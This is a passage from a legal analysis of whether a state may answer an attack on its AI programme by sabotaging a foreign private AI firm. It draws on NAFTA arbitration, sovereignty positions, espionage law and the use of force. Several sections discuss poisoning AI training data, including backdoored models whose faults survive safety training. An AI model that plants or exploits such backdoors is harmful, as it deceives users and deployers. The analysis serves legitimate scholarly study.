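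Mexico and the United States were meanwhile arguing over how much sugar Mexico could export to the United States duty-free. Mexico believed that NAFTA entitled it to export its whole surplus from October 2000, while the United States relied on a 1993 exchange of letters that set a lower limit. According to an award published by ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, the United States allowed 116,000 tons for the 2000–01 trade year and Mexico put its surplus at about 500,000. Mexico requested an arbitration panel in August 2000, but none existed by 1 January 2002, when Mexico began to charge a 20 per cent tax on soft drinks made with any sweetener other than cane sugar.

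Corn Products International, one of the American producers, claimed that its customers immediately switched to cane sugar. According to a later award, also published by ICSID, it had to close a plant and sharply reduce its Mexican production. The company brought its claim under the part of NAFTA that let investors sue a host government directly. Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) and Tate & Lyle jointly brought a similar case. Cargill brought another, in which it also complained about a permit requirement for imported syrup.

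Whitsitt (2009), in *Tribunal rejects the Defense of Countermeasures in recently published Corn Products International*, describes Mexico's main defence. Mexico argued that the tax was a countermeasure against earlier American breaches of NAFTA, including obstruction of the procedure for settling the sugar dispute, and that this excused the tax towards both the United States and the company. State A makes the same argument, that a government may answer another government's breach by harming a private firm from that country.

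The ADM tribunal ruled first, in November 2007, and accepted part of the argument. A majority held that NAFTA's standards for the treatment of investors were obligations between the three governments, and that investors had only a procedural right to enforce them through arbitration. On that view, a valid countermeasure against the United States would also have excused Mexico from liability to ADM.

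Mexico still lost, because the tax did not meet the conditions for a countermeasure. The tribunal found that Mexico had not adopted it to induce American compliance. Mexican legislators had said their aim was to protect the domestic sugar industry. The tribunal also found the tax disproportionate, since Mexico could have pressed the United States without impairing investors' protections. One arbitrator, Arthur Rovine, agreed with the result but thought that investors held substantive rights of their own.

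The Corn Products tribunal took Rovine's side of that argument in January 2008. It held that Mexico had breached its duty to treat the company no less favourably than competing Mexican sugar producers. It also rejected the countermeasures defence in principle. Whitsitt reports that, in the tribunal's view, a state could not defend itself against an investor's claim by citing wrongdoing by the investor's home state. On this approach, it does not matter how serious the American breach was or how carefully Mexico designed the tax.

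The Cargill tribunal reached the same conclusion in September 2009. It reasoned that a countermeasure might excuse Mexico's breach of an obligation to the United States, but not of obligations to an American investor. The three awards cost Mexico more than $170 million. Corn Products collected $58.4 million in January 2011, according to eFeedLink's *Corn Products International gains US$58.4 million* (2011).

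### Why the tribunals disagreed about investors' rights

NAFTA's text supports both readings. It required each government to give certain treatment "to investors of another Party", which identifies who benefits but not who holds the right. The ADM majority treated this as a promise between governments, like most promises in trade treaties, with arbitration added as a convenient way to enforce it. Similarly, in traditional diplomatic protection, a government takes up its national's complaint as its own claim and can settle or abandon it.

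The other two tribunals gave more weight to how NAFTA claims worked in practice. The company started the case without needing its government's support, controlled it and received any damages. This arrangement is easier to explain if the right belonged to the company than if the company was only enforcing its government's right.

The Corn Products approach is more persuasive. If investors held no substantive rights, an American company could lose its protection in Mexico because of a sugar policy it did not make. Investment treaties exist largely to separate such companies' claims from disputes between governments. Two of the three tribunals adopted this approach, as did one member of the third. Their decisions do not bind later tribunals, and a different treaty could make clear that investors have no rights of their own.

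The cases help the AI firm less than this reasoning suggests. Investment treaties usually protect investments that nationals of one state make in the territory of the other. The American companies had businesses in Mexico, and Mexico taxed drinks there. The AI firm's laboratories and computers in State B are not an investment in State A, so an ordinary treaty between the two states would not protect them from sabotage.

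The answer changes if the outage also disables a subsidiary or data centre that the firm has in State A, because the firm might then claim compensation from State A under an investment treaty. On the Corn Products approach, State A could not defend against the claim by proving State B's attack. State A could reduce that risk by confining the outage to systems in State B.

### Staff and users

A firm's employees and customers may have rights even when the firm has none. Article 50(1)(b) of the ILC Articles requires countermeasures to respect fundamental human rights but does not list them. Schmitt includes, at a minimum, the rights that governments may not suspend even in war or a national emergency, such as the right to life. He considers it unsettled whether countermeasures must also respect other rights, including privacy and data protection.

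In its commentary, the Commission relies on a 1997 statement about economic sanctions by the United Nations Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The committee distinguished between pressuring a country's governing elite and inflicting suffering on its most vulnerable groups. The Commission also cites the wartime ban on starving civilians and the rule that no people may be deprived of its means of subsistence.

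Schmitt infers a general disposition against countermeasures that affect the civilian population rather than press the government. Read broadly, this would defeat the permissive view, because pressure through a private firm always affects civilians first. But the examples in the Commission's commentary concern hunger and severe deprivation, and the commentary accepts that countermeasures may bankrupt companies. The better reading allows ordinary commercial losses but not threats to life, health or subsistence.

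The harm to most of the firm's staff would fall on the permitted side of that line. They might lose a month's work and perhaps their pay, as workers may when a trade measure closes an export market. That hardship is real, but it is hard to describe as a breach of a right that no emergency can suspend.

How the law treats harm to users depends on what they use the service for. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, a worked example from the centre that led the Tallinn project, concerns a country that ignores a request to help stop cyber attacks from its territory after one of them causes a fatal air crash. A flood of traffic then hits hundreds of its government servers, and its people can no longer use electronic prescriptions, file tax returns online or buy electronic tickets for public transport. *Scenario 06* concludes that the operation does not, on its face, violate the obligations that countermeasures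 must respect.

That conclusion favours State A, since an outage at an AI firm may disrupt less than the loss of a prescription system. But CCDCOE gives it in a single sentence and does not consider what happens to patients who cannot get their medicine. If hospitals in State B use the firm's models to read scans, or ambulance services use them to direct crews, a 30-day outage could endanger lives. State A could try to leave those services running, but it should choose another target if it cannot separate them from the rest.

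Covert corruption is more dangerous for users than an outage. A hospital whose software stops working knows it needs a substitute, but a hospital with a faulty model may keep using it because State A has hidden the fault. Even if State A intended only to waste the firm's training time, it could not be sure the firm would discover the problem before releasing the model.

State A might reply that it owes human rights obligations mainly to people in its own territory or under its control. States and courts disagree about how far these obligations extend to people abroad whom a government affects only remotely. If State A owes the users no such obligations, its countermeasure cannot breach them. But the Commission's own sources weaken this reply. The 1997 statement concerned the inhabitants of countries under sanctions, nearly all of whom live outside the states imposing the sanctions. Article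 50(1)(b) would also have little effect if it applied only within the injured state's territory.

### Servers and customers in other countries

An AI firm may be based in State B, rent computers in State C, and serve customers in fifty other countries. State B's breach does not excuse State A for violating its obligations to those other countries, including State C. But causing a country inconvenience is legally different from violating its rights.

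The distinction goes back at least to the *Cysne*, a Portuguese ship that Germany sank during the First World War while Portugal was neutral. Germany defended the sinking as a reprisal for Britain's conduct of the war at sea. In 1930 an arbitral tribunal ruled that a state may take reprisals only against the state that provoked them. It accepted that a lawful reprisal might affect nationals of an innocent country, but only as an indirect and unintentional consequence that the injured state would try to avoid or limit. The Commission applies the principle to countermeasures, which may affect third parties incidentally as long as they do not breach a separate obligation to those parties.

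If State A takes the firm offline by disabling rented servers in State C, it acts directly on State C's territory. Most states that have published a view on sovereignty would regard at least some such operations as violations of it, and State C has done nothing that would justify one. State A cannot call the effect on State C incidental, because disabling those servers was the method it chose.

When State A disables servers in State B, customers in State C may also lose access. Any contract they have is with the firm, not State A. Their losses resemble those of a foreign business that depended on a suspended trade route. State C has a legal complaint only if State A owed it some obligation concerning the service, perhaps under a telecommunications treaty. Proportionality limits how much of this spillover State A may cause.

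These lines are hard to follow in cyber operations. Schmitt warns that effects can spread through connected networks. In his example, a measure against one country's private banks also breaches duties to other states. State A would have to find out where the firm's systems are and what else runs on them. A training cluster in State B that only one firm uses is a more suitable target than a cloud provider that hospitals and governments in several countries rely on.

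Covert corruption is again hard to justify. A corrupted model may be copied, sold and built into products in other countries, and State A may be unable to trace it, whereas an outage can be confined to known machines. Damage to a hospital or government system in State C might then be a foreseeable result of State A's operation and, depending on its effects, a breach of State C's sovereignty.

### Foreign owners

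Investors in State C may own much of the firm, and an outage would reduce the value of their shares. The leading case on whether their government can claim for that loss is *Barcelona Traction*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1970. The company in that case was incorporated in Canada and supplied electricity in Spain, where a court had declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium brought a claim against Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders.

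The court rejected the claim because Belgium had no standing to bring it. The measures Belgium complained of had been directed at the company, and ordinarily only the company's own state, Canada, could act for it. The shareholders had lost money, but harm to their interests did not in itself breach their rights. The court recognised an exception for measures aimed at shareholders' own rights, such as the right to receive a declared dividend, to vote at meetings, or to share in any assets left when the company is wound up.

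On that reasoning, State C ordinarily has no claim merely because its investors own shares in a State B company whose computers State A has shut down. The shutdown does not take away the shareholders' votes or declared dividends. An investment treaty can give shareholders broader protection, as NAFTA did for Corn Products, which owned its Mexican business through a subsidiary. But a treaty between States A and C would usually protect investments in those two states, not shares in a company that operates in State B.

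State A also has to check where the firm is incorporated. If the company that owns the computers in State B is registered in State C, State C can argue that State A has injured one of its nationals, not just shareholders in a foreign company. *Barcelona Traction* would not bar that claim, but State C would still have to identify an obligation that State A breached. State B's earlier attack would not excuse a breach of State C's rights.

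### What bars the operation and what only adds liability

Private ownership does not in itself bar the outage. State A must still direct the measure at State B, so it should address its demand to State B's government. If State A asked the firm for money in return for restoring its systems, it would be extorting a company that owes it nothing. Choosing the firm because it competes with State A's own companies would also suggest that State B's compliance was not the real aim. Mexico's defence in the ADM case failed partly for a similar reason.

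State A also needs to explain plausibly how the firm's losses would influence State B's government. A company that supplies State B's ministries or employs thousands of its voters is a more credible target than a small one whose collapse would barely affect the government. The ILC Articles do not require proof that the pressure will work, but harm that could not realistically influence State B looks like punishment.

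Article 22 excuses an act only if it meets the conditions for countermeasures, which include respect for fundamental human rights. An operation that breached those rights would therefore be unlawful towards State B, and State B could object to it even if the victims could also bring their own claims. If an outage would cut off emergency care, State A would have to exclude that service or abandon the operation.

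Breaches of a third state's rights have a narrower effect. Article 22 applies separately to the obligations owed to each state, so the same outage can be lawful towards State B and wrongful towards State C. State C could demand that State A stop and make reparation, and might take countermeasures of its own. Schmitt applies this reasoning to a countermeasure launched from a third state's territory, which may breach obligations to that state and still be lawful towards the responsible state.

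Article 22's relative approach is a better guide than Rule 25 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* to what State B may complain about. Rule 25 sounds stricter because it prohibits a countermeasure that would violate State C's rights, while Article 22 only denies an excuse for that violation. Under Rule 25, State A should not proceed if it expects such a violation. But the rule protects State C, and it would be strange if State B could escape the consequences of its own attack by relying on State C's rights.

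Under the Corn Products approach, an investor's treaty claim works the same way. If the outage also damages the firm's subsidiary in State A, State A may owe the firm compensation even though the measure is justified towards State B.

These objections mostly limit how State A may design the 30-day outage. It should confine the outage to systems in State B, spare services on which lives depend, and expect to compensate others whose rights it violates. The permissive view does not justify the other operations. Deleting a private firm's models is no easier to reverse than deleting a state's, and physical damage can still amount to a use of force. Covert corruption is also objectionable because State A may lose control of who is harmed, which could include patients and governments in countries that had no part in the dispute.

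## The view that sabotage below the level of force breaks no rule

Some lawyers argue that no rule of international law forbids careful sabotage below the level of force. They therefore class State A's operations as retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaches no obligation, whereas the restrictive and permissive views both treat them as breaches that need an excuse. If the operations are retorsion, State A could skip the demand, keep its role secret and act simply to slow State B down. The drawback is that State B can defend its original attack with the same argument.

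### Corn and Jensen on poisoning AI data

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, apply this view to AI in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024). They ask whether the United States could lawfully hold back China's AI research through data poisoning, which is corrupting the data a model learns from to skew its results. They conclude that international law does not rule out such operations, but say they are not advocating them.

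Supporters of this view point out that states have long used sabotage in peacetime. In 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, Germany destroyed two million tons of war materials at a depot in New York harbour. In the early 1980s, the United States supplied the Soviet Union with software containing hidden malicious code, which they say led to a major pipeline disaster. They compare sabotage to espionage and find no rule that makes sabotage wrongful in itself.

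An operation may still break a more general rule, so they test data poisoning against the bans on force and intervention. They think it is unlikely to be a use of force, because the vast majority of cyber operations fall short of one, even when they disrupt systems. Many writers regard Stuxnet, the malware that damaged more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, as a use of force, but according to Corn and Jensen no state has called it one.

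Intervention requires coercion, which they judge by the intended outcome. Corrupting data may be coercive if the aim is to dictate China's decisions or take away one of its protected powers, but it is not coercive in itself. Whether the data are public or private makes little difference to whether the act is coercive. They conclude that carefully designed operations against China's AI data "would not otherwise be barred by international law".

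They also find that China's research is extremely unlikely to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack on the United States, and that in most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either. A government that fears a rival's progress therefore has no claim to self-defence and seldom any claim to countermeasures. If it wants to sabotage first, it has to argue that the sabotage breaks no rule. State A has a stronger case because State B attacked it, but the firm's research does not strengthen that case.

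The historical examples are weak support for this view. The depot and pipeline cases involved physical destruction, so if they showed that sabotage is lawful, they would also show that blowing things up is lawful, which Corn and Jensen do not claim. States also tend to sabotage in secret, and a state that denies an operation does not claim that it was lawful. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) cites the International Court of Justice's reasoning in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment that breaches weaken a customary rule only when the state claims its conduct is lawful.

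Corn and Jensen can reply that they do not need to find a rule that permits data poisoning, because states are free to do what no rule prohibits. The United Kingdom reasoned similarly in 2021, when it said that any prohibition must be clearly established in custom or in a treaty. But in their post, Corn and Jensen consider only whether data poisoning would be a use of force or a prohibited intervention, not whether it would violate China's sovereignty. Their full chapter, *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023), also reviews principles of sovereignty and reaches much the same conclusion. That conclusion is hard to defend unless sovereignty is not a separate rule, or the operation does too little harm to violate it.

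### Whether sovereignty is a rule

Corn and Taylor (2017), in *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber*, found too little evidence that states treat sovereignty as an independent rule for cyber operations below the thresholds of force and intervention. They argued that it is instead a principle that guides states and from which binding rules derive. Both had been senior lawyers at the US Department of Defense, which conducts many of America's cyber operations.

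The British government took this position in 2018. Its Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said he was "not persuaded" that the general principle of sovereignty produced any ban on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. A later Attorney General, Suella Braverman, repeated the point in *International Law in Future Frontiers* (2022).

The American position is less clear. Visek (2024), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, recalls a 2016 speech in which the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said that remote operations on another state's territory were not unlawful in themselves, particularly if they had little or no effect. Egan added that some operations below the level of force could still be unlawful. In 2021 the United States said the same of some operations that are neither force nor intervention, but did not say which rule they would break. Its position therefore does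 not support a general claim that sabotage below those levels is lawful.

The Tallinn experts and most states that have published a view disagree with the United Kingdom. CCDCOE's *Sovereignty*, a collection of national positions, includes a Dutch statement that relies on the *Nicaragua* judgment, in which the court found that the United States had breached Nicaragua's sovereignty. Japan cites the same case and notes that the court found this breach, which consisted of flights over Nicaraguan territory, in addition to unlawful intervention. That separate finding is a serious problem for the claim that sovereignty is only a source of other rules.

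A defender of the British view can answer that a ban on sending aircraft into another country does not automatically extend to reaching its computers from abroad. The New Zealand foreign ministry's *The Application of International Law to State Activities in Cyberspace* partly agrees. It treats territorial sovereignty as a rule that applies to cyber operations, but says that more state practice is needed to define the rule's precise limits. This is a better response to the novelty of cyber operations than denying the rule altogether. Most NATO members also treat sovereignty as a rule, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarises a 2026 analysis of their positions.

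### How much harm is enough

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* describes three ways a remote operation can violate sovereignty. It can cause physical damage, make systems lose functionality, or interfere with functions that belong to government, such as elections, tax collection and national defence. Such interference can violate sovereignty without damaging anything.

If State A's operation physically damages the firm's data centre, it violates State B's sovereignty on nearly every account that treats sovereignty as a rule.

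States disagree more about how serious a loss of functionality has to be to count as a violation. Canada's 2022 threshold is among the most demanding. Canada requires significant harmful effects similar to those of physical damage, and considers an operation probably not a violation if the victim only has to reboot a machine or reinstall its operating system. Norway considers that using software to encrypt data and make them unusable "for a substantial period of time" may be a violation. In a position paper published in 2026, Slovenia generally treats an intended loss of functionality as wrongful even if it is temporary, and extends this protection to private infrastructure. Costa Rica also protects equipment regardless of who owns it.

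Under Slovenia's approach, the 30-day outage violates State B's sovereignty. It probably does under Norway's approach too, since a month is a substantial period for a company to be without its systems. The result under Canada's approach is less certain because the firm's computers would work again as soon as State A lifted the outage. But Canada also considers how much an operation disrupts economic activity and essential services, so a month without a major AI provider might still count as a violation.

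If functionality refers only to the machines, permanently deleting every model in a firm's data centre causes no loss of functionality, even though the firm has lost its most valuable property. Several governments have taken positions that avoid this result. Denmark said in a 2023 paper that altering or deleting data may violate sovereignty even without physical damage or loss of functionality, depending on the nature, scale and effects of the operation. Sweden took a similar view in 2022 and included private systems. The Czech Republic counts damage to or disruption of infrastructure as a violation if it has a significant impact on national security or the economy.

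These positions leave room for argument in individual cases, but deletion on the scale of the test case should count as a violation of sovereignty. If encrypting a model for a month is a violation, permanently erasing it should be one too.

Data poisoning best supports Corn and Jensen's view, because the harm may stay hidden. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major AI models for as little as $60. A model trained on poisoned data can behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and standard safety training may fail to remove the fault. The model is arguably impaired from the start, but the victim may be unable to show it for months or years. Kurosaki concludes that a test based on effects gives little protection at the moment of intrusion.

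But that is largely a problem of proof, and an operation does not become lawful because its victim has yet to discover the damage. A corruption that sets the firm back a few days may be too minor to violate sovereignty, but it would do little to slow the firm down. State A would get a useful delay if the firm lost months of work, but it could hardly call those effects negligible. New Zealand would also consider the objective of the operation and the nature of the target, so choosing a strategically important firm in order to delay it would count against State A.

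### France's wider test

France sets a lower threshold in its 2019 position, under which any unauthorised penetration of French systems by another state may be at least a breach of sovereignty. The African Union, which has 55 members, goes further and calls any unauthorised access by a state to infrastructure on foreign territory unlawful. On this approach, State A breaches its obligation when it enters the firm's network, whatever it does there, so it would make no difference how carefully Corn and Jensen's operators design their tools.

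Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving in this direction. He argues that governments will want the protection as they come to regard AI models and training data as national security assets, and that so many states take the wider view that it is hard to see it as anything but the emerging rule. His evidence supports a trend better than a settled result. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that New Zealand, in its 2025 update, denies that every unauthorised intrusion violates sovereignty. Canada also rejects the wider test, and the 2026 analysis of NATO positions found that most allies would not regard negligible effects as a breach.

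Some supporters of the wider test also have not committed to all of its consequences. South Korea considers unauthorised access a violation of sovereignty, but Shin (2025) points out in *National Position of the Republic of Korea* that the country has not said whether such a violation would justify countermeasures. State A therefore cannot assume that every state that objects to intrusion would accept a countermeasure in response.

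### Whether harm to one company harms the state

State A could also cite a paper for Chatham House, a London policy institute, which argues that a cyberattack on a single private company usually violates neither sovereignty nor the ban on intervention, because running a company is not a function of the state. In one of the paper's examples, a foreign agent shuts down a dominant internet platform for three days, which only inconveniences the population. The paper finds no violation in that case, but it would find one if, for instance, many people could submit welfare claims only through that platform.

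Some state practice supports this view. In 2014 attackers whom many suspect of acting for Iran permanently erased a vast quantity of data from hard drives at the Sands Casino in the United States. The American government treated the attack as a crime and did not call it a violation of international law. It responded more strongly to an attack on Sony Pictures the same year, in which malware disabled more than 70 per cent of the company's computers. It blamed North Korea and imposed sanctions, but Secretary of State John Kerry spoke of a violation of "international norms" and did not name a legal rule.

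The Sands attack is the closest of these cases to deleting the firm's models. But a government may have many reasons not to accuse another state of breaking international law, such as keeping its own options open. The national positions are also more direct evidence of what governments think the law is, and Norway, Poland, Sweden, Slovenia and Costa Rica all say that sovereignty protects private infrastructure. The Chatham House argument is convincing about governmental functions, but much less so as a reason to ignore serious damage to private property on a state's territory.

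### Coercion and a delayed laboratory

If sovereignty does not bar the sabotage, the ban on intervention still might. The ban protects matters that each state may decide for itself, such as its economic and political system and its foreign policy. These include whether State B funds, restricts or promotes AI research, but ordinarily not a private firm's training schedule, because the government does not decide it.

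Governments and lawyers also understand coercion in two ways. The narrower understanding is that State A must be trying to force State B's government to make a particular choice. The broader one requires only that State A deprive that government of control over a reserved matter. Slovenia's position paper contains elements of both. It describes coercion as intentionally depriving a state of the ability to "control, decide upon, or govern" governmental matters, but adds that the intervention should be intended to change the state's behaviour.

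Suppose State A secretly corrupts the firm's training to gain three months. State B's government does not know about the operation and faces no demand, so State A has not forced it to choose anything. State B also keeps control of its AI policy, since it can still fund other laboratories, change its regulations or do nothing, although the company progresses more slowly than it expected. On either understanding of coercion, delaying one private laboratory is probably not intervention.

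This changes if the government depends on the firm. If the firm is building a system for State B's armed forces, for example, the delay may prevent the government from carrying out its defence policy. Attacking every leading laboratory in State B would also be more serious than attacking one. Chatham House draws a similar distinction for banks. Iran's campaign against the American financial sector from 2011 to 2013 brought 176 days of attacks and cost banks tens of millions of dollars. Chatham House thinks the campaign could have amounted to intervention because it put pressure on a whole sector.

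The sabotage would also become intervention if State A demanded that State B give up AI research, but not if it demanded the reparation that State B already owes. Secrecy therefore helps State A under the rule on intervention, but it also prevents covert corruption from qualifying as a countermeasure.

### Stolen model weights

If State B only steals a model, it copies the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that allow the model to work. Egan argued in 2016 that almost every state collects intelligence abroad, which indicates that international law does not prohibit the practice as such. Canada says that cyber espionage does not violate territorial sovereignty. Egan also cautioned that "intelligence collection" has no fixed definition, so a particular operation may still break a rule. For example, if State B's service disabled State A's systems to reach the weights, State A could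 complain about the damage.

Copying a model does not by itself cause physical damage or loss of functionality, and Kurosaki observes that it does not compel the victim's government to change any decision. Under the Tallinn and British approaches, State A would therefore usually have no breach to respond to.

Opposition to this view is growing. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, argues that the African Union's statement makes it very hard to maintain that harmless cyber espionage is lawful. Austria said in 2024 that industrial cyber espionage may breach sovereignty, and Brazil says that intercepting telecommunications is wrongful. Poland lists the theft of public bodies' data as an example of a violation, which would help State A because its programme is public.

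Kurosaki also argues that weights differ from the secrets that spies have traditionally stolen. In 2015 intruders took the background-investigation records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, and a former director of the CIA and the National Security Agency called the theft "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki says those records contained information about American capabilities, whereas a model's weights are the capability itself. He notes that the United States imposed export controls on the weights of advanced models on national security grounds, although it rescinded the rule in May 2025.

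The comparison shows why the theft matters, but not that it is unlawful. State A still has its models after State B copies them, so it has lost only its exclusive use of the capability. Governments have always spied on secrets vital to other states' security, and the value of a secret has not made stealing it a breach of international law. Unless State A accepts the French or African Union test, or can point to a treaty that the theft violated, it probably has no right to take countermeasures. It could still respond with retorsion.

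### The symmetry between attack and answer

The three approaches to sovereignty apply to State B's acts in the same way as to State A's:

| Operation | No separate rule (United Kingdom) | Harmful effects (Tallinn experts) | Unauthorised access (African Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State B copies State A's models | Probably no breach | Usually no breach | Breach |
| State B corrupts State A's training run and deletes its models | Breach only if coercive | Probably a breach | Breach |
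| State A causes a 30-day outage at the firm | Breach only if coercive | Probably a breach | Breach |
| State A permanently deletes the firm's models | Breach only if coercive | Probably a breach | Breach |
| State A covertly corrupts the firm's training | Probably no breach | Breach if the harm is significant, though hard to prove at first | Breach |
| State A physically damages the data centre | Breach if coercive or a use of force | Breach | Breach |

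If State A maintains that sabotage of AI development breaks no rule, it cannot easily call State B's corruption of its training run a breach. Without a breach, State A has no legal claim to the $400 million and no right to take countermeasures. Both states may keep sabotaging each other until one state's sabotage amounts to force or intervention.

Kurosaki describes the same problem for the United Kingdom and the United States. Their legal positions let their intelligence agencies operate in foreign networks but leave their own AI systems exposed. His example is a 2023 trial in which Britain, the United States and Australia retrained AI models aboard drones in flight. If an adversary had poisoned the shared data, Britain would have had no clear basis for calling this a violation of its sovereignty, and so no basis for countermeasures. Meanwhile, both governments have joined Pax Silica, an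 American-led initiative whose 24 signatories promise to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control".

State A can try to distinguish the two acts by their effects. State B caused a $400 million loss and a three-month delay, so State A could consistently call that a breach while maintaining that an hour's interruption at the firm is not. The argument does not cover the four operations State A is considering, all of which would do substantial harm if they succeeded.

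A better distinction is that State B attacked a public programme and State A would attack a private firm. If the programme serves national defence, corrupting it may interfere with a governmental function, whereas an outage at the firm may not. Norway lists altering or deleting data needed for key defence activities as an example of such interference. But if the programme mainly develops commercial models, it is harder to call its work a function that only a government performs. The distinction also does not answer the argument about loss of functionality, because most states that have addressed the point protect private systems too.

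The distinction disappears if State B's service deleted the models of a private laboratory in State A, and State A wants to shut down the firm in response. State A can say that serious harm to a private laboratory violates the sovereignty of the state where it operates. It then has a claim against State B, but shutting down the firm would also violate sovereignty and would have to qualify as a countermeasure. Or State A can adopt the Chatham House view that such attacks are ordinarily matters for criminal law, in which case it needs no excuse for the shutdown but has no international claim for the harm to its laboratory.

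State A could argue in the alternative, without committing to either view of sovereignty. If disabling AI systems violates sovereignty, State B violated it first and the outage is a countermeasure. If it doesn't, the outage needs no excuse. The argument is sound for an outage that meets the conditions for countermeasures, since State A is protected on either view. It does not protect permanent deletion, which has no excuse if it is a breach.

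The argument also fails when State B has done something less serious than State A plans to do. If State B only copied State A's models, most Western governments would probably say that it broke no rule, but many of them would say that causing a 30-day outage does break one. State A would then have committed the first breach in the dispute, and State B, as the injured state, would have a right to take countermeasures.

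## The view that self-defence, limited force or necessity permits it

Even if State A concedes that deletion, covert corruption and physical damage are not countermeasures, it could invoke self-defence, the plea of necessity, or a right that some lawyers recognise to use limited force against attacks too small to justify self-defence. None of these grounds requires the damage to be reversible, so they appeal to a government that wants to destroy something. But each has its own conditions, and most of those conditions make it hard to justify an operation against a firm that had no part in the attack.

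### When a cyber operation is a use of force

Article 50(1)(a) of the ILC Articles excludes the threat or use of force from countermeasures, so State A needs to know which of its four operations count as force. The UN Charter does not define the term. Lawyers usually compare a cyber operation's "scale and effects", a phrase from the International Court of Justice's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, with those of physical force. Schmitt and Johnson (2021), in *Responding to Hostile Cyber Operations*, find broad consensus that an operation is a use of force if it injures or kills people, or causes more than trivial physical damage. If State A makes the data centre's cooling fail and the chips burn out, it has used force, and the operation cannot be a countermeasure.

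There is much less agreement about operations that cause no physical damage. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* lists factors including severity (how much harm the operation does), directness (how closely the harm follows from it) and invasiveness (how far it intrudes into the target's systems). These are a guide to how states are likely to judge an operation, not a formula. France uses similar criteria, such as the extent of the intrusion, the intended effects, the nature of the target and whether the military was behind the operation. The Netherlands does not rule out treating an operation with very serious financial or economic effects as a use of force.

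The United States seems to be stricter. In 2020 Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's top lawyer, said the department's lawyers consider whether an operation causes physical injury or damage that would count as force if a missile or mine had caused it. NATO members have agreed to assess each incident individually.

Permanently deleting the firm's models would be invasive, since State A would have to get deep into the firm's systems, and direct, since the loss would be immediate. Its severity is harder to judge, because the firm might lose its most valuable property but nobody would be hurt and the machines would still work. Under Ney's approach, the deletion is probably not force. Under the French and Dutch approaches, whether it is force would depend on the consequences for State B as a whole, and the loss of one company's models is hard to compare with a missile strike unless much of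 the country relies on them.

The 30-day outage is less severe because it is temporary. Tsagourias (2015), in *The Law Applicable to Countermeasures against Low-Intensity Cyber Operations*, sees growing acceptance that significantly disrupting a state's critical infrastructure is equivalent to force. An outage that stopped hospitals or power stations might therefore count as force, but one that only closed an AI company for a month probably would not. The ban on forcible countermeasures thus clearly rules out only the physical damage. The main objection to deletion is still that State A cannot reverse it.

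The same test applies to what State B did, which creates a risk for any government that answers in kind. Schmitt and Johnson describe a victim that regards a cyber operation as an ordinary breach and responds with a similar one as a countermeasure. If other states consider the original operation a use of force, they will consider the response one too, and therefore unlawful. State A would face this problem if it deleted the firm's models because State B had deleted State A's. The more strongly State A argued that deletion is force, the harder it would be to defend its own deletion as a countermeasure.

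### The gap below armed attack

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua*, the court held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. A state can therefore suffer an unlawful use of force without gaining any right to use force in return. The court said that the victim of lesser force could take proportionate countermeasures, but as Tsagourias points out, it did not clarify whether these could themselves be forcible.

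Stuxnet falls in or near this gap. Schmitt and Johnson think it was clearly a use of force but find no consensus on whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack.

Robert Jennings, a British judge who dissented in *Nicaragua*, thought it was dangerous to define self-defence so strictly that it excludes smaller attacks. The Charter's designers had expected the United Nations to supply the force that individual states were giving up, but Jennings wrote that this "essential element in the Charter design is totally missing" (quoted in Zweifach 2012, *Plugging the Gap*). A strict definition therefore leaves victims of smaller attacks with neither United Nations protection nor a right to protect themselves by force. Tsagourias adds that attackers will use low-level force more often if they face few consequences.

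State B's attack on the AI programme would fall short of an armed attack on almost any published view. France's position, which Schmitt and Johnson call the most robust, requires substantial loss of life or considerable physical or economic damage. France's example is a failure of critical infrastructure that could paralyse "whole swathes of the country's activity". A loss of $400 million and a three-month delay to one programme are serious but far less severe than that. The theft of State A's models is even further from the threshold. State A would therefore need a rule that allows force against something less than an armed attack.

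### Judge Simma and limited defensive force

The best-known proposal for such a rule arose from fighting in the Persian Gulf. The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms there in 1987 and 1988 after attacks on shipping, including a missile strike on the tanker Sea Isle City and a mine explosion that damaged the warship Samuel B. Roberts. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice rejected the American claim of self-defence.

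Judge Bruno Simma agreed with that conclusion but not with all of the court's reasoning. He worried that the judgment might give the impression that a state may never answer smaller attacks with military measures. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma*, Simma (2003) proposed that the victim of hostile military action below an armed attack may take "proportionate and immediate" defensive measures that are also military, provided they stay below the scale of full self-defence. He relied on the *Nicaragua* judgment's reference to proportionate countermeasures, which only the immediate victim could take.

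It would be strange if a warship's crew had to hold their fire until a gunboat's attack was grave enough for a court to call it an armed attack. In a comparable cyber case, State B might send commands from a server that overheat the chips in State A's data centre. On Simma's approach, State A could respond by burning out that server, even if the damage to its chips was too limited to be an armed attack.

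Simma's exception is narrower than governments seeking to retaliate might hope, and he found that the American strikes on the platforms did not meet its test. Much of his opinion criticises the court for not condemning unlawful force more firmly. He quoted the court's 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, which rejected a British claim to armed self-help as "the manifestation of a policy of force".

The exception would not cover any of State A's operations against the firm. Wrecking the firm's data centre would not defend State A's programme, because the attack does not come from there. If State B's service has already withdrawn, there is no attack left for State A to repel. If the service only altered and deleted data, many governments would doubt that it used force.

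### Forcible reprisals

Tsagourias goes further than Simma and argues that a state may answer low-level cyber force with forcible reprisals. The International Law Commission excluded force from countermeasures but said that separate rules govern the use of force. Tsagourias thinks the Commission did not decide whether those rules forbid every forcible reprisal.

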